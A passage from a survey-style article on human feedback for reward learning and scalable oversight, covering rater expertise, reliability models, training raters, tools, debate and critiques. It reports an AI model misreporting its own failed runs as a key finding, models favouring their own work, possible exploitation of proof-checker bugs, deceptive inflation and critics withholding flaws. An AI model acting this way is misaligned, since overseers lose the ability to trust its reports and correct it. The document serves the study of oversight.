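Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also point out that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may be rationalisations. A third possibility is that a larger model would have made better use of the criteria. The study measures how well one model imitates each expert, so it can't show how much the experts disagreed about the same proposal. Still, it gives developers a reason to collect experts' labels even when they already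 have the experts' rules.

### Knowledge or care?

Experts and novices differ most clearly when raters need specialist knowledge to interpret what they are shown. For example, most people can't tell when a fluent English translation misrepresents the Chinese original. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* cites gaps in raters' knowledge as one reason learned reward functions often favour long or agreeable answers over factually correct ones. Expertise matters less when the question is how somebody felt or what they enjoyed reading, and an expert's training can even be misleading in those cases.

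One result doesn't fit this account. Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed closely on how much practical advice a reply contained, with a median of 0.77, but the crowd's agreement with them was only 0.34, even though people don't need a background in communication to notice advice. The crowdworkers may have paid less attention, and Kumar and colleagues list a difference in effort among their possible explanations.

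The same doubt applies to the translation study. Professionals differ from crowdworkers in knowledge, working methods and pay, and neither study separated the effects of these differences. A developer who pays for experts may partly be paying for more careful work. If so, paying crowdworkers to take longer might achieve some of the same improvement for less money.

### Sending each question to the right person

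Experts are expensive and few of them know everything, so a developer will often have a mixed group of raters. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let a rater's reliability depend on the question:

$$P_k(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \mathrm{logistic}\big(\beta_k(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\,\Delta\big)$$

Here Δ is the difference in partial return between the two segments, and $\beta_k(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ is how reliably rater $k$ judges that particular pair.

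Suppose a tax lawyer has a β of 2 on tax clauses and 0.1 on employment clauses, and an employment lawyer has the reverse. When the true difference in quality between two clauses is 1, each lawyer picks the better clause 88% of the time in their own field and 52% of the time in the other's. A program that sends every question to the right lawyer therefore gets 88% of its labels correct, compared with about 70% if it assigns the lawyers at random.

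Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested whether experts give better comparisons using four simulated raters, each an expert on a different part of the task. A simulated walking robot earned an average return of 259 when the program assigned raters at random and 890, out of a possible 1,000, when it always asked the most expert rater. On a pole-balancing task, the average rose from 396 to 756, but those results varied widely between runs.

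Some comparisons are unsuitable for any rater, expert or novice, such as whether a good tax clause is better than a good employment clause. The program can avoid these by asking raters to compare only similar segments. Doing so raised the walking robot's return to 950 but reduced the return in pole balancing to 580, possibly because comparisons of very similar segments provide little information. The best return in pole balancing, 794, came from choosing similar pairs for which the program's predictions were still uncertain.

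The program could pick the right rater only because the researchers had told it every β. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody has this information about real people.

### When a less reliable rater is more useful

The most reliable rater isn't always the best one to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) chooses raters by the expected value of the information in their answers. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), the program also decides when a question is worth asking and plans several steps ahead.

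In their example, a program recommends conferences to a student and can ask professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. Applied papers are worth 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. At the first conference, 80% of the papers are applied and 20% are theory, so the average paper is worth 6.6. At the second, 20% are applied and 80% are benchmark papers, so the average is 5.6. If applied papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the program should recommend the second conference instead. The program therefore has to learn how much better applied papers are than benchmark papers.

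A program that infers the size of a difference from a rater's error rate needs a rater who makes mistakes. A professor with a β of 50 would prefer applied papers practically every time, whether they were better by 3 or by 1, so the program can't infer the size of the difference from this professor's choices.

But if the professor is too unreliable, the program needs far too many labels. In the example, a professor with a β of 0.01 would choose applied papers 50.7% of the time if the difference were 3 and 50.2% if it were 1. The program would need roughly 100,000 labels to tell those rates apart. A professor with a β of 1 would choose them 95% and 73% of the time in those two cases, and about 30 labels would usually be enough. Even then, the method relies on noise in the way that Knox and colleagues called a crutch.

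In 20 simulated versions of the task, the program that chose which professors to ask learned the most accurate relevance scores. Without that choice, it typically failed to identify the best conference. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) extends the approach to chatbots, selecting conversations and raters together.

Freedman and colleagues assume that all the raters want the same thing and differ only in how reliably they judge it. That may not be true of the trained writers and general readers. If the two groups like different books, a program that makes this assumption will treat their difference in taste as a difference in skill.

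### Telling a knowledgeable rater from a confident one

With real people, a program has to estimate each rater's reliability from their labels. But β measures how consistently someone follows a reward function, and a person can be consistently wrong. In the corridor, the rater who didn't know about the tunnel was more consistent than one who knew would have been, so a program that took consistency as a sign of expertise would rate the less informed person as more reliable.

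Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, try to catch raters who are consistently wrong. They replace β with a trust value $\alpha_k$ that can be negative:

$$P_k(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \mathrm{logistic}(\alpha_k\,\Delta)$$

The program estimates the reward function and every rater's trust value together. A rater's trust value rises if their labels mostly agree with the current reward estimate. If the labels look random, the trust value moves towards zero and the labels have little effect on the estimate. If the labels mostly contradict the estimate, the trust value becomes negative and the program learns from the opposite of what the rater chose.

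The labels alone can't show which raters are right, though. If the program flips the sign of the reward function and of every trust value, $\alpha_k\Delta$ stays the same, so both versions fit the labels equally well. Hosseini and colleagues let the majority decide by starting the program with equal trust in every rater and a reward estimate of zero, so that the larger group sets its initial direction.

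In simulations with three reliable raters and one who reversed every preference, the program found the right reward function in all 200 runs. It never did so with one reliable rater and three who reversed every preference. Adding raters who answered at random usually made little difference. Success also depended heavily on the starting point. When the program began with a large random reward estimate, it succeeded in only 36% of runs with three reliable raters and one who reversed every preference.

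The majority rule is risky when experts are scarce. Suppose this program learned from Chakrabarty and colleagues' readers, everyone gave the same number of labels on the "instructions only" excerpts, and the only thing that mattered was whether a person or a chatbot had written each one. The 516 general readers would outvote the 28 trained writers, so the program would start out favouring AI text. It would then give the writers negative trust, because their labels mostly favour human text. Since the writers are also more consistent, their reversed labels would carry more weight per person than anyone else's, and the program would treat their dislike of AI text as strong evidence that the text was good.

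A single trust value also can't describe someone who is knowledgeable about most things and wrong about one. The rater in the corridor may judge every ordinary route well and go wrong only near the tunnel. Trusting this rater highly preserves the mistake, but lowering the trust value gives too little weight to their good labels. Letting trust vary with the question, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman do with β, would solve this if the program knew which questions the rater gets wrong.

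A developer can't tell how accurate raters are from their ordinary labels alone. Having several people judge some of the same pairs shows where they disagree, but finding out who is right requires some pairs with known answers. With 25 such pairs and a pass mark of 17, about 5% of people who guess would pass, and about 5% of people who are normally right 80% of the time would fail.

The pairs have to test the right knowledge. The corridor rater would pass easily if none of the pairs involved a tunnel, and only someone who knew about the tunnel would think to include one. A developer without that knowledge could check raters' predictions against outcomes. For example, raters could predict how many steps the robot will need from square 1, and the developer could then let it explore from there. If the robot arrived in 1 step, the developer would lose some trust in a rater who had confidently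 said 6.

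## Can training, better questions or tools supply the missing knowledge?

A developer can try to inform the raters it already has instead of looking for better-informed ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with the delivery van task from the earlier study by Knox and colleagues. All subjects first learned the rules and rewards. To get labels that fit the preference model the learning program would assume, the researchers then steered some subjects towards partial return and others towards regret (how far a segment falls short of the best available decisions). A control group got no steering.

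The table shows how often a subject chose the segment that the target model scores higher.

| What the team changed | Target model | Subjects (steered, control) | Match, control | Match, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the numbers | Partial return | 39, 42 | 49% | 75% |
| Showed the numbers | Regret | 43, 42 | 56% | 76% |
| Taught the calculation | Partial return | 10, 10 | 54% | 76% |
| Taught the calculation | Regret | 10, 10 | 69% | 75% |
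| Taught it, then changed the game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60% | 86% |
| Taught it, then changed the game | Regret | 10, 10 | 73% | 73% |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 55% | 65% |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9, 9 | 70% | 69% |

### Showing raters the numbers

In the first experiment, each subject compared 35 to 50 pairs and answered "Which shows better behavior?" One group saw each van's score so far, which is its partial return. Another saw the best score possible from the start, the best score still possible after the van's moves, and the difference between the two. This difference is the van's regret, and it was labelled "opportunity cost". Nobody told the subjects to use these numbers, but about three-quarters of their labels agreed with the numbers they saw. The reward functions learned from these labels led to near-optimal driving more often than the control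 group's at almost every dataset size.

This is a proof of concept, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that developers collect labels to learn. A developer could instead show estimates based on the program's current guess, but raters might copy the program's mistakes. If its map of the corridor lacked the tunnel, the display would show too low an estimate for the robot heading there, and even a rater who knew about the tunnel might defer to the display.

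### Teaching raters to calculate

Training doesn't need a display, so the second experiment is closer to something a developer could use. One group learned to calculate the score so far, and the other learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which adds the most the van could still earn. Both segments in a pair started on the same square, so ranking them by this number gives the same order as ranking by regret.

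Subjects practised calculating each quantity on three segments. They then compared six pairs unaided, read a worked example, compared six more with feedback, learned which considerations to ignore, and compared a final six. In the real labelling, they answered a question about the quantity they had learned to calculate, such as "Which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?"

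Both kinds of training brought the labels significantly closer to the target model, but they roughly doubled the length of the study. Labels from regret training also produced near-optimal driving more often than the control group's labels, but labels from partial-return training did not, even though they followed the assumed formula much more closely. This was probably because the randomly generated pairs included too few in which the van reached its destination early, which is the problem with constants from the earlier delivery study. Adding 50 computer-labelled pairs of that kind improved the results considerably. Training raters to follow a formula therefore doesn't help with things that can't be inferred under that formula from the pairs they see.

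### Moving to a new game

A developer who knew the rewards for the real task would not need raters, so training has to use a different task. In the next experiment, subjects learned their rule with the van and then judged a spaceship flying to Earth. An ordinary move had a reward of -5 instead of -1, and crossing an asteroid field had a reward of -15. Subjects learned these new rewards before they gave any labels.

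Training in partial return carried over to the new environment, but training in regret didn't. To work out a partial return, a subject only has to add up the rewards for what happens on the screen, so a new list of rewards is enough. Working out regret also requires finding the best route to Earth from where each segment ends, on an unfamiliar map, and knowing good routes for the van doesn't help.

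Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame mental load, and their survey supports them. On a scale from 1 to 7, subjects trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained in partial return. They also rated their own skill at the calculation lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0. Neither difference was significant in the experiment that kept the van game, where regret training had worked. Subjects trained in regret agreed with their rule more (6.6) than the others agreed with theirs (4.8), so they weren't rejecting it. They had learned to consider what would happen later, but they still didn't know what would happen later in the new game.

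The team also points out that the control group's labels already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement. This can only partly explain the result, because 27% of those labels still went against the regret model. The labels from regret training led to near-optimal behaviour in the new game more often than the control group's did, even though they matched the regret model no better.

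### Why untrained raters already look ahead

Regret matched the control group's labels better than partial return did in all four experiments in the table, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This was true in the van training experiment even though the control group had practised with the running score on the screen and nobody had taught them to calculate what the van could still earn.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that people can judge regret quickly by intuition, and that teaching them to calculate it may have made the task harder. When both vans start from the same square, people can often choose between them by seeing at a glance which is better placed to reach the destination. Subjects also knew that reaching the destination was worth 50 points, so it would have been strange to ignore whether the van was getting closer. After the van experiment, subjects trained in partial return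 rated their agreement with the rule they were taught at only 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained in regret.

People normally consider the future when they judge, which helps explain why the contractors who judged Enduro in 2017 rewarded mere progress towards overtaking. For the same reason, telling people to ignore the future changes their labels more than telling them to consider it.

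### Changing only the question

Rewording a question takes almost no effort. One group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first wording moved labels towards partial return by a modest but statistically significant amount, while the second made no significant difference. With nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Of the 60 people recruited, the team had excluded 33 for poor comprehension or inattention.

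A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. A good decision could then turn out badly, so the experiment could separate judgements of decisions from judgements of outcomes. One group answered the earlier decision-making question. Another was asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to direct them towards expected outcomes.

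Neither question made labels fit its intended model significantly better. The "start with" question made them fit regret significantly better, which the team hadn't intended. The control group's labels matched the outcome model 68% of the time and regret 66%, too close to show which model better describes how people naturally judge. The researchers chose their wordings by a vote and still predicted the effects wrongly, so a developer who rewords a question should measure how the new wording changes the labels.

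### Whose preference is it?

One objection is that if a developer trains people to judge in a certain way, their labels may express the developer's view instead of their own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods don't change a person's reward function, only how the person expresses it as a preference. Someone who says which van has the higher score so far is reporting a measurement, and a program given the question can interpret the answer correctly. The researchers also suggest collecting both kinds of label, because together they contain more information than either alone.

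The reply is convincing when the training concerns how to combine things the rater already values. But the experiments can't show that training leaves people's values unchanged, because the team gave every subject the same reward function to judge by. Training raters on one task and having them label another is a sensible precaution, since feedback about a van's petrol costs teaches them little about what to value in a chatbot. Training them with feedback on which chatbot answer is "correct" would be harder to defend.

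Even without steering, labels don't necessarily express people's own views. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who knew they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

### Checking instead of guessing

Training can't give a rater a fact that nobody involved knows, but a tool sometimes can. The rater who saw a suspicious gap in the installation log could have tested the installation by running a small program that needs CUDA. As with hindsight simulation, the rater would then have had evidence instead of a guess.

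*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested tools with human raters who compared chatbot answers. The same raters labelled three similar sets of answer pairs under different conditions, and the team used each set to improve a reward model that started with an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What the raters had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 |
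| Notes on the task and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, including search and other tools | 74.2 |

The full protocol required raters to search the web to check factual claims and to have a language model run any code. They could also consult AI assistants, but had to make the final judgement themselves. Reward models trained on the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test. That difference makes the benefit of the notes over plain labelling uncertain, but it is too small to explain the benefit of the full protocol.

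These scores measure the resulting reward model, not how many labels were right. Some of the improvement may also have come from the AI assistants' opinions, though filtering the data with language models alone added only 0.1 points in a related test. The steering objection applies to the guidelines too, because a language model drafted them and they specify what a good answer should contain.

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave similar tools to AI judges. In the factual test, the team planted errors in one of two long answers. In the programming test, the judge had to distinguish a correct solution to a hard problem from a failed attempt by GPT-4.

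| Task and judge | Right without tools | Right with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Facts, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

Without tools, the programming judge did worse than chance. It tended to prefer GPT-4's failed attempts, perhaps because it favoured a style like its own. Running the code mostly corrected this. On factual comparisons, the detailed prompt helped nearly as much as web search. Among other things, it told the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. Non-expert human raters picked the answer without planted errors 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie, but the team didn't test whether tools would have helped them.

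Tools didn't always help. On 116 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judge with the detailed prompt and no tools beat every judge that had tools, though tools helped on another set. On simple programming tasks, where the better judges were already right more than 97% of the time, adding tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. The team also examined 30 failures on material the tools weren't built for. In 9 of them the judge had picked the wrong tool, and in 18 it would have been wrong without tools as well. The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so newer judges would probably be more accurate without tools and gain less from them on the easier tasks.

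### Judging software by using it

Someone reviewing a game would normally play it, but most AI judges only read its code. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) had a model operate web applications with a mouse and keyboard for up to 30 actions, then gave an AI judge the record of the session. It compared the judge's choices with human votes on 6,858 pairs of websites, cast by people who had spent between one and ten minutes using them.

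With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, agreement with the voters was 65.6% from code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with a record of the application in use. Even random clicking produced some of the benefit. GPT 5.6 Luna showed no significant gain as the judge. Chi and colleagues suspect that this model is better at reading code than at using visual information.

The benefit was clearer when the question had a definite answer. People checked whether games met 412 requirements, such as letting the player stand on a platform. Using the game raised the judge's accuracy from 77.0% to 81.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from catching faults. The judge identified 71% of the broken requirements after using the game, compared with 63% from code alone, and recognised more than 90% of the working ones either way.

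In that test, the judge had a list of things to check. When it had to work out for itself what was broken, it struggled with or without access to the running game. A rater with a tool still has to think of what to check and use the tool competently. Chi and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, WebDevJudge, in which an agent that operated websites judged them less accurately than the best models that only inspected them, because it made mistakes in planning and carrying out its tests.

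### Leaving a pair unanswered

A rater who can't judge a comparison can at least say so. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, used one person's comparisons of short simulated clips to teach a drone to fly continuous vertical loops. The person saw 1,064 pairs and answered "I can't tell" for 64 of them. The team replaced those pairs, which left 1,000 labels, including 76 ties. The resulting policy flew the loops in simulation and on a real drone.

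A learning program treats a tie, unlike an answer of "can't tell", as evidence that two segments are equally good. If a rater hasn't reached page 30 of a contract and calls two drafts equal, the program learns that the liability clause on that page does no harm. Forcing raters to guess has much the same effect. If they answer "can't tell" and the developer drops the pair, the program learns nothing from it, which is better than learning something false.

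The answer also shows where raters need help. In the van training experiment, the control group used it 27 times in 500 comparisons, the group trained in regret 9 times, and the group trained in partial return 3 times. A developer who drops these pairs will have too few examples of whatever raters find hard to judge. Sending the pairs to someone with more time, more knowledge or a suitable tool would be better. Neither study tested this, or compared learning with and without the option.

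A "can't tell" option reveals gaps in raters' knowledge only when the raters notice them. The person who didn't know about the tunnel would have no reason to choose "can't tell". Merk and colleagues point out that people watching a drone can see the shape of its path, but not how much energy it uses or exactly how fast it rotates, and that what they see depends on the camera angle. The annotator in their study nevertheless gave a usable label for 94% of the pairs.

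That annotator had also written a reward formula for the same manoeuvre, but their choices agreed with it only 60.7% of the time, excluding ties. Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula missed qualities people care about, such as smoothness and timing. Part of the disagreement may instead arise because the formula penalises abrupt control commands, which a viewer can't see directly. With only one annotator, the study can't separate these explanations from ordinary inconsistency.

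### A few good labels or many cheap ones

Training, tools and extra time all make labels more expensive. Suppose an informed rater is right 88% of the time and an uninformed one 60%. If the uninformed raters make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of about 33 of them is as reliable as one informed label. The informed label is then the better buy if it costs less than about 33 times as much as an uninformed one. If the uninformed raters all share the same false belief, adding more of them doesn't help.

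Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, looked for the best way to divide a fixed labeling budget. They trained a language model to answer yes-or-no questions, using correct labels at a notional $1 each and labels from a much smaller model at $0.10 each. Buying only cheap labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best with a few hundred dollars, and buying only correct labels worked best with several thousand.

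| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Cheap labels are right often enough to improve the model at first, but after a while more of them add little, and money is better spent on correct labels. Larger models needed fewer correct labels, probably because they could already answer most of the questions and only had to learn the task. That is encouraging for developers who can afford only a few expert judgements. But these labels were answers to factual questions, not comparisons, and a small model's mistakes may be less systematic than those of people who share a false belief.

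Work on comparisons also shows that quantity can't make up for poor quality. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked comparisons to their data, their reward model did no better than before. After people and language models filtered and corrected the data, about 290,000 comparisons were enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model that beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. People checked only a small part of that data, and language models guided by the people's labels checked the rest.

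*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar use for a small set of good labels. The study compared 45,000 human votes from Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, with 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash. The human votes alone produced a better reward model than either the AI labels alone or the two sets mixed together. The mixture did better than the human votes alone only when some labels were given more weight than others.

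To set the weights, the program trains a reward model and calculates how weighting each label slightly more would change the model's errors on a small trusted set. It then adjusts the weights and repeats. In another test, the team used 6,796 trusted comparisons on science, mathematics and coding to weight 155,577 ordinary votes. On similar comparisons that the program hadn't seen, the typical probability it gave to the preferred answer rose from 0.52 to 0.57. Some of the gain probably came from favouring votes on relevant topics, not just votes from better-informed people.

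Driss and colleagues also asked whether training directly on the trusted comparisons would work better. At every budget they tried, they got the best results by keeping 250 of these comparisons to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data.

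## How can people judge agents that outperform them?

Testing raters on pairs with known answers requires someone who knows the answers. When an agent is superhuman at a task, meaning that it performs the task better than its raters, there may be no one who does. The raters still know what they want and can often recognise a good result, but they no longer know the optimal value of each position or why one action was better than another.

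*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that beats the best human players of an online strategy game. Two players move armies around a grid, each seeing only their own squares and the ones next to them, and a player wins by capturing the other's base. Capturing a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 units. The castle then produces one unit every second turn, so it takes 80 to 100 turns, or 40 to 50 seconds of play, to replace them. Whether the capture was wise depends on whether the opponent can attack in the meantime, and the opponent's army is mostly out of sight. A clip as short as those in the 2017 experiments would cover only two to four turns.

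Suppose a familiar move leads to a position worth 6 no matter who plays on from it. The agent prefers a strange move, which leads to a position worth 8 if the agent plays on but 3 if the rater does. A rater who sees only the moves, and judges them by how they would play on themselves, picks the familiar one 95% of the time under the standard formula. If the same rater watches both games to the end, they pick the strange one 88% of the time. Training on the first set of labels would teach the agent to play more like the rater.

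### Results or decisions?

Judging an agent by its results lets it find methods no rater would have thought of. But a single result may be luck, and a rare disaster may take a long time to appear. If an agent ruins one job in 1,000, a developer has to watch about 3,000 jobs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The rater must also see the whole result, since otherwise training may lead to deceptive inflation, where behaviour looks better than it is.

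Raters who judge decisions can stop a bad plan before anyone carries it out, and they don't reward luck. But they need to understand the plan. A rater who rejects whatever they can't follow limits the agent to their own level. One who relies on the agent's explanation may approve a bad plan because the explanation is convincing, as people accepted wrong answers in the study by Wen and colleagues.

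### A win record

Straka and colleagues used no human comparisons. Their agent played against itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then played on the game's public ladder for two months, winning 946 of 1,147 rated games and finishing first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A player only as strong as the second human would win at least 32 of 50 games against them about 3% of the time.

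People could draw the conclusion without understanding the moves. They needed to know who won, how strong the opponents were, and that nobody had selected only the favourable games. The agent's 201 losses were tolerable in a game, but would be unacceptable in many jobs outside games.

The designers of an earlier bot for the same game used their own knowledge of it to choose extra rewards for intermediate progress. Straka and colleagues tested how much such hints help. After 24 hours of training, agents with hints were strong enough to win about 70% of games against agents without them, and after 48 hours about 63%. The final agent trained for much longer without any hints. In this game, people's knowledge of intermediate positions mainly saved training time.

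### A proof that nobody had understood

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that nobody had yet understood it.

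The certification answered four questions, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier on the Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement mean what it should?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Do the proof checkers accept the proof?

Programs can settle the last three, but the first needs someone who knows the mathematics. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when n is 3 or more. It looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

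For the Riemann hypothesis this question was easy, because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib and Alpöge's proof had to match it exactly. Other statements are much longer and harder to check. An AI system has proved the classification of all finite simple groups, a major theorem in algebra, but the definitions behind the formal statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He says the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. This is somewhat reassuring, because a garbled theorem will often be false, but it can also be true and easier to prove. Of the 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

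People also have to trust the checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in them. Some people wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had seen no AI do this unless someone asked it to, but he still wrote a checker and a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The community used this checker on the Riemann proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the checks on all 175,187 modules. One independent checker accepted the full proof in 28 minutes.

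This establishes that the proof is correct, but a rater asked which of two correct proofs is more illuminating would still have to understand both.

### When the only standard is an opinion

Most work has neither a final score nor a proof checker. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose between proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers rated them separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The team kept the 92 pairs of proposals where the raters were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

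| Who judged, and on what | Agreement with the researchers' labels |
|---|---|
| Other researchers, labels from before discussion | 53% |
| Other researchers, confident labels from after discussion | 68% |
| Other researchers, the final 92 pairs (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, the final 92 pairs | 60% |

The 77% is an estimate because in many pairs no other researcher had rated both proposals. In the 50 pairs where one had, agreement was 83%. The best model, Fable 5, was only just distinguishable from guessing, since the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the top scorers on general tests of AI agents.

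A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough time to form a considered view. The benchmark would also be hard to use on a superhuman model. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the right answer is whatever the researchers preferred, and if a model made a better choice than they did, it would be marked as a mistake.

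*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures research judgement by results instead. A model designs experiments on a fixed problem, a separate AI agent runs them, and the score depends on how much computing the model needs to match an expert. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. The benchmarks test different skills, because *TasteVal* supplies the problem, while *TASTE* involves judging which project is worth doing. Even so, models did far better on *TasteVal*, where experimental results determine the score.

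Epoch AI, a research group, graded models on tasks from its own staff's work, using the standard it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top two models met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, set the limit on answer length so low in one experiment that 22% of runs returned nothing. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who read only the conclusion would have had little reason to doubt it.

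*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let them grade themselves. Epoch's staff could grade this work because they could still do it better. A scale that stops at the employee standard can't measure how far a model exceeds it.

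### Critiques

Scalable oversight is research on helping people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Most of its methods use AI to supply knowledge that the rater lacks. To test these methods, researchers need questions that they can answer but the judge can't, so they usually hide information from the judge or use a weaker AI model as the judge. With a superhuman agent, nobody would know the correct answers to check the judgments against.

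The simplest method is to have a model list the flaws in an answer before the rater judges it. A rater with five minutes may never reach the liability clause on page 30 of a contract, but can read it in seconds if the model quotes it. In an early experiment, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques.

The discussions in *TASTE* are recent evidence that hearing objections helps, although the critics were people. Some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal, and a colleague could point out the mistake at once. Discussion and the confidence filter together raised agreement by 15 percentage points, but Baig and colleagues don't attribute the whole gain to discussion.

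The main weakness of critiques is that raters can check the flaws a critic reports, but not any serious ones it misses or withholds. Developers can measure a critic's honesty and skill by planting flaws and counting how many it reports. But they can plant only flaws they understand, and a superhuman agent's work may contain other kinds.

### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. Each model has an incentive to expose what the other hides. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges made more mistakes with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of these mistakes happened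 because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Khan and colleagues ran a debate experiment in 2024. Judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while the debaters could quote from it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a harder test, with five experiments, 507 people and ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expertise to assess. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Judges who were very confident after the debate were more reliable. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but its statistical test (p = 1.0) doesn't support that claim.

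Weaker AI judges didn't improve in the same way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable about AI judges, but it addresses a narrower question, which is whether a weak judge's labels are better for training a stronger model when the judge uses debate rather than consultancy or grading the answer alone. Until it is clear when AI judges benefit, a developer can't assume that they will stand in for people.

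The best-known theoretical objection to debate is that a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate, even if the honest debater knows the conclusion is false. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded with a version of debate in which one model breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability of each, so the second model doesn't have to find the exact flaw. They prove that an honest debater can win without using much more computation than its opponent, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. It is not yet known whether real arguments meet that condition.

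### Splitting the task

A person who can't judge a whole piece of work may be able to judge its parts. Iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues in 2018, splits a hard question into easier ones and uses the combined answers to train a model to answer the hard question directly. That model can then help with even harder questions. The rater needs to know how to judge each small step and whether the steps together answer the question, but not how to produce the whole answer.

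This works well for the Riemann proof because every step in its 17 million lines is simple enough for a program to check, and the rules of logic guarantee that correct steps lead to a correct conclusion. Few other tasks have this guarantee, and human checks also go wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes a check that lets a false claim through from one that the person carries out incorrectly.

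Small error rates add up over many judgements. If a task has 100 parts and a person judges each correctly 99% of the time, the chance that all 100 judgements are right is only 37%. If three people judge each part and the majority decides, that chance rises to 97%, provided their mistakes are independent.

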